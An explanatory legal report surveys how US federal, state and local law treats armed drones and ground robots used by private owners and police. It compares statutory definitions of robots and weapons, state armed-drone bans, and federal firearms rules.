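# American law on armed drones and robots in private and police hands

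## The machines and the layers of law that apply to them

An armed robot is a drone or ground robot that carries a weapon, or is used as one, against people or property. A drone is an aircraft with no person aboard, flown remotely or by software. Militaries have used armed drones abroad for more than two decades. Cases inside the United States are fewer and more varied. They include a hobbyist who mounts a pistol on a quadcopter, a company that wants to put stun guns on drones to stop school shootings, and a police team with a robot outside a barricaded man's door. No single American statute covers all of them. Congress, state legislatures, city councils, police departments and courts each make some of the rules.

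The rules for armed drones are far more developed than the rules for armed ground robots. Since 2018, federal law has prohibited people from flying a drone with a dangerous weapon attached unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorizes it. No comparable federal rule exists for ground robots. Much of the difference probably exists because drones are legally aircraft, and the federal government already had an agency for aircraft, but none for robots, when people began putting guns on drones.

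### The machines

Police bomb squads began using ground robots in the 1980s, and the practice became widespread in the early 2000s, according to the computer scientist Robin Murphy in Governing's *Police 'Robot Dogs' Raise Concerns as More Departments Adopt Them*. Most of these robots run on wheels or tracks, and an officer steers them from a safe distance. Many carry a disrupter, a device that breaks up an explosive by firing water or a projectile at it. Boston Dynamics, which makes the four-legged robot Spot, says the operator of a water disrupter places it near the suspect package and triggers a jet that tears through a backpack, disables the electronics and knocks the bomb's parts apart.

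A bomb squad's disrupter is not built to hurt people, but it fires from a robot on command, so a ban on armed robots has to account for it. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes a Massachusetts bill that exempted police bomb squads. The bill was an example of a general ban, a law that forbids armed robots to everyone it does not exempt.

Four-legged robots are newer to police work. One model, Spot, weighs 75 pounds, climbs stairs, opens doors and starts at around $100,000. Governing reports that more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada were using it by late 2025. Accessories raise the price a good deal. Massachusetts State Police paid about $250,000 for each of their two, and Seattle's bomb squad spent $360,000 on one, according to TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog* (2026). Terpstra's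 *New records detail ICE's plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* (2026) reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has a contract to use Spot in hazardous places such as border tunnels. ICE also spent about $78,000 on another maker's robot, which sets off smoke bombs.

Drones are the most numerous of the three, and the law defines them most exactly. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* defines an unmanned aircraft as one operated "without the possibility of direct human intervention from within or on the aircraft." A small one weighs less than 55 pounds, including any gun or other load it carries. According to the FAA's *What To Know About Drones*, a person who flies for fun must pass a basic safety test, stay below 400 feet and keep the drone in sight, while anyone who flies for another purpose needs a pilot certificate.

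Police departments increasingly fly drones to emergency calls ahead of their officers, a practice called "drone as first responder." These drones almost always carry a camera. Chula Vista, California, began the practice in 2018, and its police department's own records show drones reaching the most serious calls in 3.9 minutes on average, compared with 6.3 minutes for patrol units. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes arming police drones, found that more than 1,000 public safety agencies held the necessary federal waivers by February 2026.

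### Who steers and who fires

A person controls the movement and firing of a remotely operated machine in real time. An autonomous machine can carry out some function, such as moving, choosing a target or firing, without a person's command at that moment. Real machines mix the two. *Regulating Police Robots* (Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, 2023) describes a spectrum. At one end, an officer drives the robot directly, perhaps with software that stops it from hitting a wall. Further along, the officer sends the robot to a location, watches its progress and can override it. At the far end, the officer sets only a high-level goal, such as patrolling a parking lot, and the robot does the rest unsupervised.

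One robot may operate at several of these points, so "autonomous" is useful only when it describes a specific function. Spot can run an inspection route alone, but in a standoff an officer guides it with a tablet. Police drones are quickly becoming more autonomous. The EFF describes programs in which software launches and flies the aircraft and one operator handles several at once. A drone that flies itself to an address and then waits for an officer's decision is autonomous in its movement and remotely operated in everything else. The federal definition of an unmanned aircraft covers both autonomous and remotely operated flight, since it depends on whether anyone aboard could intervene.

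### Lethal and less-lethal weapons

In 2016, Dallas police killed a sniper with an explosive charge carried by a bomb-disposal robot. *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'* (Har and Lauer, 2022) describes this as the first police killing of its kind. Ghost Robotics, a maker of four-legged robots, has demonstrated one with a firearm.

A less-lethal weapon, such as a stun gun, pepper spray, tear gas, a rubber bullet or a beanbag round, is meant to stop a person without killing, though it can still kill. The distinction between lethal and less-lethal weapons matters politically. Police in Oakland, California, gave up a plan to arm robots with shotguns after a public outcry but kept pepper spray, Fortune (2022) reported. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill on armed robots in 2024, he defended remotely operated robots that deliver less-lethal force to drive barricaded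 suspects into the open, according to his veto message as quoted in Police Magazine.

It is unclear whether such robots would reduce violence, because police have used force by robot so rarely that there is little evidence. Isaacs and colleagues give arguments on both sides. Officers have to stand close to use a stun gun, so they often cannot use one against an armed person. A robot could let them use it where they would otherwise shoot. An officer out of danger can also wait. But a suspect who is only a figure on a screen may be easier to hurt, and several people watching the same feed may each feel less responsible.

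A robot can also take part in a use of force, meaning physical compulsion by police from restraint to killing, without carrying a weapon. In 2024, Massachusetts police used a Spot robot to corner a man who had taken his mother hostage and fired at officers, and then used tear gas. Sacramento County sheriff's officials described a more unusual case in *California Deputies Used Drone With Magnet to Disarm Suspect During Standoff* (2026).

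### Who makes the law

Congress writes federal aviation law, and the FAA enforces it. The federal government also influences police robotics through funding, such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency grant that paid for Seattle's Spot robot.

The states hold the general power over crime and public safety. Embry-Riddle's *State Drone Laws* starts from the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution neither delegates to the federal government nor denies to the states. Klein and Williams, in *How 2026 Became a Turning Point for Drone Policy*, count 38 states with new drone bills and 23 with new drone laws. Many such laws do not concern weapons. Ohio's, for instance, sets out when police need a warrant for a drone search, according to Police1's *New Ohio police drone law stipulates warrant requirements, exceptions* (2026).

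Sources differ on which states have laws that address weapons on drones. Isaacs and colleagues found twenty states with laws on police drones in 2023 and listed seven of them as addressing weapons. Yet TheBlaze (2017), citing the National Conference of State Legislatures, had already named five states that forbade anyone to use an armed drone (Nevada, North Carolina, Vermont, Wisconsin and Oregon), and none of the five is among the seven. Both lists are probably incomplete. Isaacs and colleagues found almost nothing on police ground robots except proposed bills.

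City councils control police budgets, and some control purchases. A California statute, AB 481, requires police departments to give notice and adopt a policy before they acquire drones and other equipment it classes as military, and to report on the equipment's use every year. Where no such statute exists, a council may have no say in what the police buy. New York's police bought a Spot robot dog and a patrol robot without a council vote by paying with money from forfeited property.

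Police departments write their own policies on force, and many of these simply repeat the constitutional standard that force be reasonable. Courts apply the Constitution itself, mostly after the fact, once someone has sued or been charged. The Fourth Amendment limits searches and seizures by the government, including seizures by force, and the Second Amendment limits how governments may restrict private people's arms.

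Preemption is the rule that federal law displaces state or local law that conflicts with it or enters a field reserved for federal regulation. For drones, that field is aviation safety and the efficient use of airspace. Outside it, states and cities may generally regulate what people do with drones.

The FAA's *State and Local Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Fact Sheet* (2023) illustrates the limits on state and local drone laws with a case from Newton, Massachusetts. The city required permission from the landowner for any drone flight below 400 feet over private property, and from the city for flights over public land. In 2017 a federal court struck down the rule because the two requirements together amounted to a ban on drones in the city. The FAA expects state laws on trespass, harassment, reckless endangerment and police operations to stand. As a rough test, it suggests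 that a law about how people use a drone is more likely to stand than a law about where it may fly. A state ban on arming drones looks like a law about use, which is some reason to think it would stand. Aviation law does not cover ground robots, so it leaves states free to regulate them, though few have.

### A handgun on a drone in a garden

Federal aviation law applies to a man who bolts a handgun to a consumer drone and hovers it over his own lawn. The FAA's *Drones and Weapons, A Dangerous Mix* (2019) warns of a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation and defines a dangerous weapon as anything used for, or readily capable of, causing death or serious injury. Flying low over his own land does not exempt him, because the FAA considers navigable airspace to extend to the ground.

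The federal rule forbids operating an armed drone, so building one does not violate it. Flying one inside a barn may also fall outside the rule, because the FAA tells commercial operators that its rules cover only outdoor flight. Local police cannot fine someone for breaking the federal rule, because Congress has not let the FAA hand its formal enforcement powers to state or local governments. They can report the person to the FAA or bring a state charge if one applies.

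In Oregon and other states that ban armed drones for everyone, the officer can rely on that ban. Elsewhere, the officer must use more general laws, such as those against reckless endangerment, state and federal gun statutes, or perhaps a city ordinance against firing a gun in town. If the man never fires and nobody is near, none of these may apply. Police policy and the Fourth Amendment bind only the government. He might argue that the Second Amendment protects his armed drone, and a court would have to decide.

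If he moves the gun from the drone to a radio-controlled truck, the aviation rule and state laws written for drones no longer apply. Ordinary gun and endangerment law still applies, as does a general ban if his state has one.

### An armed ground robot at a house

Police surround a house where a man with a rifle refuses to come out, then drive a tracked robot with a shotgun on its arm through the front door.

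No federal aviation rule applies, because the robot does not fly. An armed drone sent through the door might also fall outside those rules, given the FAA's position on indoor flight, but that position addresses commercial operators, and a court could read the weapons ban more broadly. Most states have no provision on armed ground robots. In California the department should have a policy approved by its governing body, but Fortune found that many of the early policies were vague about arming robots. A city may have its own rule. San Francisco, for example, has barred its police from using robots for deadly force since 2022. The department's general policy on force will apply, though it was probably written for an officer who is present and afraid.

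The Constitution also applies everywhere. Police ordinarily need a warrant or an emergency to enter a home, and a court would very likely treat a robot's entry as a search. Whether the operator may fire the robot's shotgun is a harder question. Courts give officers latitude to shoot because officers face danger and have to decide in seconds, but this robot's operator is sitting in a truck down the street. Isaacs and colleagues argue that firing at a robot hardly justifies force in return, though firing at police may. If the man in the house endangers neighbors or hostages, the argument for force does not depend on the threat to the robot.

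Guariglia (2026) writes for the EFF in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that lawmakers and residents across the country are finding no laws to protect them from police enforcement by armed drones and robots. That overstates the gap for drones, because Isaacs and colleagues treat the federal ban on armed drones as covering the police. It is close to right for ground robots where neither a state statute nor a city vote governs them. In those places, the police department decides for itself whether to arm a robot, and a judge may review the decision only after the robot has fired.

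## What counts as an armed robot

Aviation law covers a pistol mounted on a drone but not one mounted on a radio-controlled truck. Whether a general ban on armed robots covers the truck depends on how the ban defines "robot" and "weapon," and American legislators have not agreed on either definition.

Six texts from five states show the range of definitions. One is law, the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1613* (2025), which limits police use of robots. The governor signed it on April 28, 2025, according to the bill tracker Plural's *HB 1613* (2025). The other five are bills proposing general bans: the Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), numbered H.5444; the New York State Senate's *S. 3133* (2025); the Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1504* (2025); and two California bills that failed. Governor Newsom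 vetoed the first, AB 2681, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 2681* (2024). Its successor was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 93* (2025).

| Text | Machines it covers | Weapons it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts H.5444 | A device "capable of locomotion, navigation, movement or flight" that works at a distance from its operator or supervisor | Any device "designed to threaten or cause death, incapacitation or physical injury" |
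| California AB 2681 | Nearly the same, for a "mechanical device" | A device "specifically designed to threaten or cause death, incapacitation, or great bodily injury" |
| California SB 93 | As in AB 2681 | "A firearm or other deadly weapon," or a device made specifically to incapacitate |
| New York S3133 | A device that moves "on the ground" at a distance from its operator or supervisor; drones have their own definition | As in Massachusetts, with a longer list of examples |
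| Arkansas HB 1504 | A "fully or partially automated mechanical device" that moves "on the ground" at a distance from its operator; drones have their own definition | As in New York |
| North Dakota HB 1613 | A machine that will "operate in whole or in part autonomously"; drones have their own definition | Lethal weapons and "less than lethal" weapons, each with its own definition |

The general bans closely resemble one another. Boston Dynamics sponsored California's AB 2681, according to the Senate Committee on Public Safety's staff analysis for a June 2024 hearing (*AB 2681*, 2024). North Dakota's statute has a different origin and defines a robot differently.

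### Movement and distance

Under the Massachusetts wording, a machine is a robotic device if it acts "based on commands or in response to sensor data." That includes both the radio-controlled truck and a drone that flies itself to an address. The California bills also cover both kinds of machine.

None of the bills sets a minimum distance, so an officer who controls a robot by tablet from ten feet behind it is probably far enough away. The distance requirement mainly excludes machines that a person rides or holds, such as an armed truck with its driver at the wheel. The word "supervisor" covers machines that nobody is steering. Arkansas's drafters left it out, so a defendant whose robot patrols without commands could argue that it had no operator to be distant from. Including the word would have prevented that argument, though it would probably fail anyway because the same definition covers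 devices that respond only to sensor data.

New York and Arkansas define ground robots and drones separately and ban weapons on both. These definitions seem to leave out robots that operate in water. An armed robot boat, for example, is neither an aircraft nor, on the natural reading, a device that moves on the ground. Isaacs and colleagues include submersible robots in their survey of police machines. The Massachusetts and California definitions don't mention a surface, so they avoid the problem.

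Separate terms for drones and ground robots can also leave gaps when a drafter uses one and omits the other. New York's bill requires police to get a warrant before sending a "robotic device" onto private property that an officer would need a warrant to enter. The term covers only ground machines, so the requirement does not extend to drones, which police use far more often. It is unclear whether the drafters intended this.

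A gun bolted to a roof, with a camera and software that aim it at people, is a hard case for any definition that depends on movement. The gun swivels, and the Massachusetts definition includes a device capable of "movement," without qualification. But courts often read a word in a list in light of its neighbors, which here are locomotion, navigation and flight, and all of those involve travel. On that reading, the roof gun is not a robot even if it picks its own targets, but a hand-steered toy truck with a pistol is. New York's phrase "movement on the ground" supports excluding the gun even more strongly. North Dakota's definition has no movement requirement and plainly covers the gun, though only in police hands. A drafter who wants to cover fixed guns everywhere would have to name them.

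### Autonomy in North Dakota

North Dakota's legislators started with a broad definition. The version that the state House passed defined a robot as any "artificial object or system that senses, processes, and acts using technology." Police and industry objected, and their testimony appears in the North Dakota House Judiciary Committee's *2025 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2025), published with the Senate's records.

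Sheriff Jesse Jahner of Cass County told senators that the bill's definition covered body cameras, in-car computers and license plate readers. The region's bomb squad also had a robot with a "disruptor cannon," which Jahner described as a lethal weapon. The House version banned any police robot armed with a lethal weapon, so technicians might have had to handle bombs themselves. Terry Effertz of TechND, which represents the state's technology sector, said the bill should exempt similar tools, including remote-controlled bomb disposal units, and proposed limiting the definition to machines with some autonomy.

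The bill's sponsor, Representative Jared Hendrix, proposed different wording, which would have covered any "remote operated, semiautonomous, or autonomous" system and excluded license plate readers. The Senate committee instead adopted TechND's wording almost unchanged and added an exclusion for most police cameras. According to the minutes, groups that had opposed the bill accepted the changes.

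North Dakota law defines a robot as a powered machine that, once activated, will "operate in whole or in part autonomously" to do physical tasks or make decisions "without real-time human control." The statute defines "autonomously" as operating "without direct human control."

A bomb robot that an officer steers from start to finish is probably not a robot under this statute, because it does nothing without direct human control. TechND offered the wording to exclude such machines. The best counterargument is that the statute lets police use a robot's lethal weapon to neutralize an object that may explode. Police do that mostly with hand-steered robots, and courts are reluctant to read a clause in a way that leaves it almost no effect. But even if hand-steered robots are excluded, the clause would still apply to more capable machines. The definition includes any system "capable of" moving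 "independent of direct human input," and Spot can walk an inspection route alone, so it is probably a robot in North Dakota even while an officer is guiding it.

Suppose two police departments each send a shotgun into a barricaded man's house, one on an old tracked robot and the other on a Spot. An officer steers each machine and fires each gun. Oddly, the statute's limits on lethal force by robot probably apply only to the Spot, because only the Spot could have gone in without an officer steering it. The limits may cover more bomb robots as manufacturers add self-driving features to them.

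TechND reasoned that an officer at the controls is using a tool, and that new law should address machines that make their own decisions. That fairly describes what autonomy adds. But the concerns Isaacs and colleagues raise about remote force, such as an officer seeing a suspect only as a figure on a screen, arise from distance, so they apply equally to a robot that an officer steers.

North Dakota did not apply the autonomy test to drones. Like the federal definition, its definition of an unmanned aerial vehicle depends on whether anyone aboard could intervene, so it covers a drone that an officer flies by hand. A drone that flies itself seems to count as both a robot and an unmanned aerial vehicle, and the statute has different rules on lethal weapons for each. In the same session, the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *Engrossed House Bill No. 1429* (2025), on surveillance by private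 people, kept the broad "senses, processes, and acts" definition of a robot and expressly included remotely piloted aircraft, so the legislature was working with two meanings of "robot" at once.

Arkansas's bill falls between Massachusetts and North Dakota. It requires a device to be "fully or partially automated," which suggests that plain remote control is not enough, but it also describes the device as acting on commands, which suggests the opposite. The man with the radio-controlled truck would have a real argument that the bill doesn't cover his truck, though he would have no such argument in Massachusetts.

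### What makes something a weapon

All five general bans cover less-lethal weapons. Four include devices designed to cause "incapacitation" and name chemical irritants and "kinetic impact projectiles," which include rubber bullets and beanbag rounds. The fifth, SB 93, uses slightly different words to similar effect. This breadth mattered in California because AB 2681 would have stopped police from using less-lethal robots against people, a practice Newsom defended in his veto message.

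AB 2681's definition narrowed as the bill moved through the legislature. The spring 2024 version covered devices designed to cause "physical injury," while the final one covered only devices "specifically designed" to cause "great bodily injury," death or incapacitation. The change made little difference to stun guns and pepper spray, which the bill still listed by name. It would matter more for a device that causes only minor pain, such as a low-powered pellet launcher.

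A test based on design misses improvised weapons. If someone fixes a construction nail gun to a ground robot and fires it at a neighbor, the nail gun is still a device designed to fasten wood. The FAA's definition covers improvised weapons because it depends on how people use a thing and what it can do. The nail gun would be a dangerous weapon on a drone, but it would probably not be a weapon under Massachusetts's bill. SB 93's phrase "other deadly weapon" might cover it, since criminal courts often apply those words to ordinary objects that people use to kill or maim.

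The word "threaten" could broaden the definition. A prosecutor could describe a replica rifle on a robot dog as a device designed to threaten death, even though it cannot hurt anyone. SB 93's final version dropped "threaten".

A list of examples can settle some of these doubts, depending on whether it is open or closed. Massachusetts's list omits stun guns and flamethrowers, but it is open, so anything that fits the general description still counts. A stun gun plainly fits, but a flamethrower is less certain because a seller could say it is for burning brush. New York, Arkansas and AB 2681 name flamethrowers. Wisconsin prohibits weaponized drones without defining them, and News From The States reports that a proposed definition there would cover drones equipped with a stun gun, firearm, flamethrower, chemical or explosive device. A court might well treat that list as complete, and then a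 drone with a spinning blade would be legal.

A definition that names flamethrowers can also cover machines built for combat robotics, a sport in which remote-controlled robots try to wreck each other in an arena. The California committee's staff noticed that some competing robots carry flamethrowers, cannons and blades, and asked whether AB 2681 should exempt them. The final version added flamethrowers to its list and exempted competition robots without firearms.

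New York's bill has no such exemption. A competitor and instructor who commented on the New York Senate's page called this a "legal gray area." The robots' weapons are designed to damage other robots, so they fall outside the bill's general description, but two of them, flamethrowers and projectiles, are on its list. The commenter said more than 1,500 robots have competed in a Connecticut-based league since 2018, many of them traveling through New York to get there. A court could read the list as covering only flamethrowers designed to hurt people, but a hobbyist who relied on that reading would be taking a risk.

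The word "designed" matters a great deal when an officer aims a disrupter at a person. New York's bill describes disrupters as devices "designed to assist in the disposal of explosives." It lets officials operate a robot with a weapon or a disrupter for bomb disposal, and for destroying property when someone's life is in imminent danger. Massachusetts's bill and AB 2681 contain similar clauses. These clauses are exceptions to a ban that covers only robots with weapons, not separate limits on how police may use disrupters. If a disrupter is not a weapon, an officer who fires one at a person has not violated the ban.

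A prosecutor could argue that some disrupters are firearms because they fire projectiles, and the bills do list firearms. The Massachusetts bill would also require police to report each use of a robot with "a weapon or disrupter technology," so a shot at a person would at least appear in a public record.

North Dakota's two weapon terms also leave a gap. A lethal weapon is one "designed to cause serious bodily injury or death." A less than lethal weapon is one that does not create "a substantial risk" of either when a properly trained person uses it. A beanbag round that its maker designed to stop people but that often breaks bones may fit neither definition. A disrupter aimed at a person may also fit neither, though the statute's permission to use lethal weapons on explosives suggests that legislators thought of disrupters as lethal. A drafter could close the gap by defining one term as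 every weapon the other excludes.

### Carrying a weapon and being one

In 2016, Dallas police used a robot to carry a bomb and detonated it near a gunman. Their chief described a decision to "place a device on its extension." All five general bans use the phrase "equipped or mounted with a weapon." "Mounted" suggests something fixed in place, but "equipped" is broad enough to include a bomb that officers give a robot to deliver. The California committee's staff analysis concluded that AB 2681 would prohibit police from doing what Dallas police did.

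If a robot only has to hold a weapon to be covered, the ban also applies to one that picks up a suspect's gun to take it away. Sacramento deputies did something close to this with a magnet on a drone. A court would probably avoid banning this by looking at the operator's purpose, but none of the bills mentions purpose at this point. North Dakota's rule for ground robots instead restricts police from using a robot "to deploy a lethal weapon," which fits a robot that delivers a bomb better than one that removes a gun.

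An unarmed drone that someone flies into a person's face is harder still to classify, because the general bans assume two objects, a robot and a weapon on it. An ordinary camera drone was not designed to hurt anyone, so it is not a weapon, and it carries none. Existing assault law would apply to the pilot, but the bans would not. The question is closer when a company builds a drone for ramming. The EFF describes drones for schools that are designed both to crash into an attacker and to shoot irritants. The irritant brings the drone within the bans. Without it, a prosecutor would have to argue that the drone is both the weapon and the robot equipped with it.

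Legislators have tried several ways to cover the machine itself. An early 2023 version of California's *AB 79*, the forerunner of AB 2681, would have made it a crime to build or modify an unmanned vehicle "to be capable of inflicting deadly force upon a person." That wording is too broad, because any driverless vehicle the size of a car can kill a pedestrian. The bill's sponsor replaced it with the "equipped or mounted" wording.

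Arkansas's bill prohibits anyone from knowingly changing a robotic device's programming to harm a person or property, with or without a weapon. The rule would cover someone who reprograms a delivery robot to run people over, but not someone who steers the robot into them. It would not cover reprogramming a drone either, because the bill's term "robotic device" includes only machines that move on the ground.

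A 2021 New York City proposal used likely effect as the test instead. According to Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021), it would bar police from using armed robots, and from using any robot in a way "substantially likely to cause" death or serious physical injury. That would cover ramming someone with a heavy robot or firing the disrupter at a person, but it might not cover a light drone that cuts someone's cheek. The EFF wants a broader rule that bars robots and drones from inflicting any bodily harm and expressly includes "kinetic strikes."

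A robot can pin someone to the ground without injuring them. Separate provisions in the Massachusetts and New York bills would make it unlawful to use a robot to "physically restrain" a person, or to try, whether or not the robot has a weapon. Both provisions apply to the police, and neither bill's exception for bomb disposal would excuse officers who restrained someone this way. Under the Massachusetts bill, it would have been unclear whether the officers who cornered a hostage-taker with a Spot in 2024 were attempting to restrain him. Arkansas's bill and the two California bills have no such provision. In North Dakota, a department must adopt a policy on the use of force by robots and drones before it authorizes any, and pinning someone is force. But that rule, too, may not apply to a hand-steered ground robot.

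Rules about effects and conduct suit police use, because an officer decides what to do with a robot at a particular moment, but they are a poor fit for a ban on making, selling or possessing armed robots. A seller cannot know what a buyer will do, and a criminal law has to let people tell in advance whether a device is illegal. A design test does that better, which may be why all five general bans use one for at least part of what they cover. The Massachusetts and New York bills combine the two approaches, with a design test for the weapon and a conduct test for restraint. Neither bill adds a conduct test for striking people, so a person who rams someone with an unarmed drone would still have to be charged under ordinary criminal law.

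## Private owners under existing state and gun law

At least nine states make it a crime for a private person to arm a drone or to fly an armed one. Their laws differ on when the crime begins, so a person who has attached a pistol to a drone but not flown it may have committed a crime in some of these states and not in others.

### State laws on armed drones

In Florida, North Carolina and New Hampshire, a private owner probably commits a felony just by possessing an armed drone. Florida's law, *Prohibited possession, alteration, or operation of unmanned aircraft or unmanned aircraft system* in the Florida Statutes (2025), forbids people to knowingly "possess or operate" a drone with an attached weapon. *Unlawful possession and use of unmanned aircraft systems* in the North Carolina General Statutes also covers possession. So did the New Hampshire House's *House Bill 468-FN* (2025) as amended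 that February, though the wording may have changed before it became law. *SB 49 (2025)*, a page from the New Hampshire voter-information group Citizens Count, reports that the House bill became law and that a second bill then made a minor correction.

In West Virginia, Nevada and Vermont, an owner commits a crime as soon as he attaches a gun to his drone. The West Virginia Code punishes anyone who "equips" a drone with a deadly weapon, and the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Unmanned aerial vehicles* uses the verb "weaponize." Someone who buys a drone that another person has armed commits a crime in West Virginia and Nevada if he flies it. The Vermont Statutes' *Drones* forbids only equipping a drone with a weapon and firing a projectile from one, so a buyer there seems to commit no crime until he fires it.

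Oregon, Utah and Wisconsin, like the federal government, punish people for flying armed drones. The state laws are the Oregon Revised Statutes' *Weaponized unmanned aircraft systems*, the Utah Code's *Weapon attached to unmanned aircraft* (2026) and the Wisconsin Statutes' *Possession of a weaponized drone*. Wisconsin's title is misleading because the statute punishes whoever "operates" the drone, and courts generally follow a law's text over its heading. *Weaponized drone possession Wisconsin (Fines & Penalties)*, a page by the defense firm Grieve Law, follows the title and describes the crime as possession.

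| State | Acts forbidden | Weapons covered | Basic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Possessing or operating | Weapon, firearm, explosive, destructive device or ammunition | Felony: up to 5 years and $5,000 |
| North Carolina | Possessing or using | Listed weapons, and any object that can kill or seriously injure when used as a weapon | Class E felony |
| New Hampshire (February 2025 text) | Possessing or operating | Device that can kill, seriously injure or damage property, or that can fire or release a projectile | Class B felony |
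| West Virginia | Equipping or operating | Any deadly weapon | Felony: 1 to 5 years, a fine of $1,000 to $5,000, or both |
| Nevada | Weaponizing or operating | "Weaponized," with no list | Felony: 1 to 4 years and up to $5,000 |
| Vermont | Equipping, or firing a projectile | Dangerous or deadly weapon; any projectile | Up to 1 year, $1,000, or both |
| Oregon | Operating | Drone that can fire a projectile, or that someone built or modified to injure seriously | Class A misdemeanor |
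| Utah | Flying | Firearm, or object that can kill, injure or damage property (2019 text) | Class B misdemeanor |
| Wisconsin | Operating | "Weaponized," undefined | Felony: up to 6 years and $10,000 |

In Oregon, flying an armed drone is a misdemeanor, firing it is a felony, and seriously injuring someone with it is a more serious felony. Another section of the Oregon Revised Statutes (2026) makes firing at an aircraft in flight a Class A felony. Nevada also has a higher penalty for firing, but its statute applies that penalty to someone who both weaponizes the drone and discharges the weapon. Someone who only fires the weapon seems to face the lower penalty, which the defense firm Shouse Law Group gives as one to four years.

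Florida used to be among the most lenient states. Until October 2025, an armed-drone offense there was a misdemeanor punishable by at most 60 days in jail and a $500 fine, according to the Florida House of Representatives' *Unmanned Aircraft and Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill that raised the penalty. The bill, which the House passed 114 to 0, also created a separate crime, punishable by up to 30 years in prison, for flying or possessing a drone that carries a weapon of mass destruction or a convincing fake. Florida's definition of such a weapon covers poisons, germs and radiation, so a drone carrying an ordinary pipe bomb falls under the five-year provision for armed drones, though the state's explosives laws would add to the sentence.

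Some of these laws cover weapons that the proposed general bans would not. The North Carolina General Statutes, for example, would cover a nail gun on a drone. Oregon's law covers a drone "specifically designed or modified" to cause serious injury, such as one with sharpened blades that its owner means to fly into people. An earlier printing of Utah's definition, the Utah Code's *Weapon attached to unmanned aircraft* (2019), included objects that can only damage property. It also listed factors for deciding close cases, such as an object's main purpose and how it is used.

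The same broad wording also covers harmless things. On its face, Oregon's phrase "bullet or projectile" covers a paintball gun or a T-shirt cannon. Florida's list includes ammunition, so a drone that carries a box of shotgun shells to a hunting camp is arguably illegal, although it cannot fire them. Rupprecht Law, an aviation law firm, lists useful jobs that weapon bans also cover, including dropping charges to set off avalanches, lighting controlled burns and burning debris off power lines.

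The FAA can authorize such flights, but states treat its permission differently. North Carolina's ban does not apply to a drone that federal law authorizes. West Virginia lets commercial operators with FAA authorization fly in any manner consistent with federal law. Florida excuses people whom the FAA has authorized to alter a drone's identification system, but the section has no matching exception for weapons, so a contractor with federal permission to test an armed drone could still be committing a felony there. Oregon's exception is the most demanding. It requires specific FAA authorization, a nonrecreational purpose, a nonlethal projectile not meant to hurt people or animals, $1 million of liability insurance, and usually five days' notice to two state agencies. Even then, nobody may use a projectile-firing drone for crowd management.

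Rupprecht traces the federal rule and the state laws to a Connecticut teenager who mounted a gun on a drone in 2015 and later mounted a flamethrower on one. At least two of the state laws are older: Oregon's dates from 2013 and Wisconsin's from the legislative session that began that year.

Most other states appear to have no comparable ban. The Illinois General Assembly has considered House Bill 5275, which would forbid private people and companies to put firearms, weaponized lasers, irritants or any projectile on a drone. The offense would be a misdemeanor, or a felony if it hurt someone. The bill was still waiting for a House vote in April 2026, according to the General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 5275* (2026). Few legislatures seem to treat the issue as urgent. Klein and Williams sort the drone laws of 2026 into powers to disable drones, limits on where they may fly, and rules on buying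 foreign-made ones, with no category for civilian weapons.

New York took a middle course in 2026 by making it a misdemeanor to fly a drone in a "nefarious manner." The New York State Association of Chiefs of Police's *Unlawful Use of a Drone and Law Enforcement Drone Mitigation Authority* (2026) summarizes the law, which took effect on August 25. The term includes flying a drone while knowing that it is equipped to shoot, drop or spray something in a way that creates a substantial risk of injury or damage. Flying a drone armed with a pistol over an empty field might not meet that test. Recreational fliers are exempt if they comply with federal law, but flying a drone with an unauthorized gun on board violates federal law.

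### Federal gun law and ground robots

The nine state bans cover only aircraft. The Vermont Statutes' *Definitions*, for instance, define a drone as a "powered aerial vehicle." The Florida and Wisconsin bans cover only drones that fly by aerodynamic lift, so they do not apply to armed balloons.

Federal firearms law applies to a gun even when it is mounted on a drone or robot. The Gun Control Act defines a firearm as a weapon that expels a projectile by the action of an explosive, and the definition does not require that a person hold the weapon. People whom federal law bars from having guns, such as those with felony convictions, may not keep one on a robot either, because courts treat control over a gun as possession. Anyone else may generally mount a lawful pistol on a radio-controlled truck, as long as the work does not turn the gun into a type that federal law restricts more tightly.

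Private owners who arm a drone or robot are most likely to break federal gun law by accidentally building a machine gun. Federal law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically, without manual reloading, "by a single function of the trigger." Private people have been unable to acquire new ones since 1986. A small motor that pulls a pistol's trigger once each time the operator presses a button does not meet the definition, because every shot needs its own press. A motor that keeps pulling the trigger for as long as the operator holds the button does. In *United States v. Camp* (2003), the defendant had added a switch and a motor-driven fishing reel to a rifle. Pressing the switch spun the reel, which pulled the rifle's original trigger repeatedly. The defendant argued that the original trigger moved separately for each shot, but a federal appeals court treated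 the switch as the trigger and held that the rifle was a machine gun.

In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a bump stock, a sliding stock that uses recoil to help a shooter fire quickly, does not make a rifle a machine gun, because the trigger still has to reset and move again for every shot. A robot builder might now cite that ruling. But a robot's fire button acts as a second trigger, which a rifle with a bump stock lacks, so *Camp*'s reasoning probably still holds.

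The definition of a machine gun fits an autonomous gun poorly. Suppose the owner arms the gun with a switch and leaves software to fire whenever it detects a person. If the switch is the trigger, moving it once can produce many shots, and the device is a machine gun. If the trigger is the signal the software sends for each shot, the device is a semiautomatic. The prosecution would have the stronger case under *Camp*, since the switch is the only thing a person touches. The owner could respond that arming the gun is more like taking off its safety than pulling its trigger.

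Someone who cuts down a rifle so that a small robot can carry it may create a weapon that the maker must register under the National Firearms Act, which covers weapons made from a rifle if the barrel is shorter than 16 inches or the whole weapon is shorter than 26. The act also covers bombs, grenades, mines and similar explosives as "destructive devices." Possessing an unregistered one is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, whether or not it is mounted on a robot.

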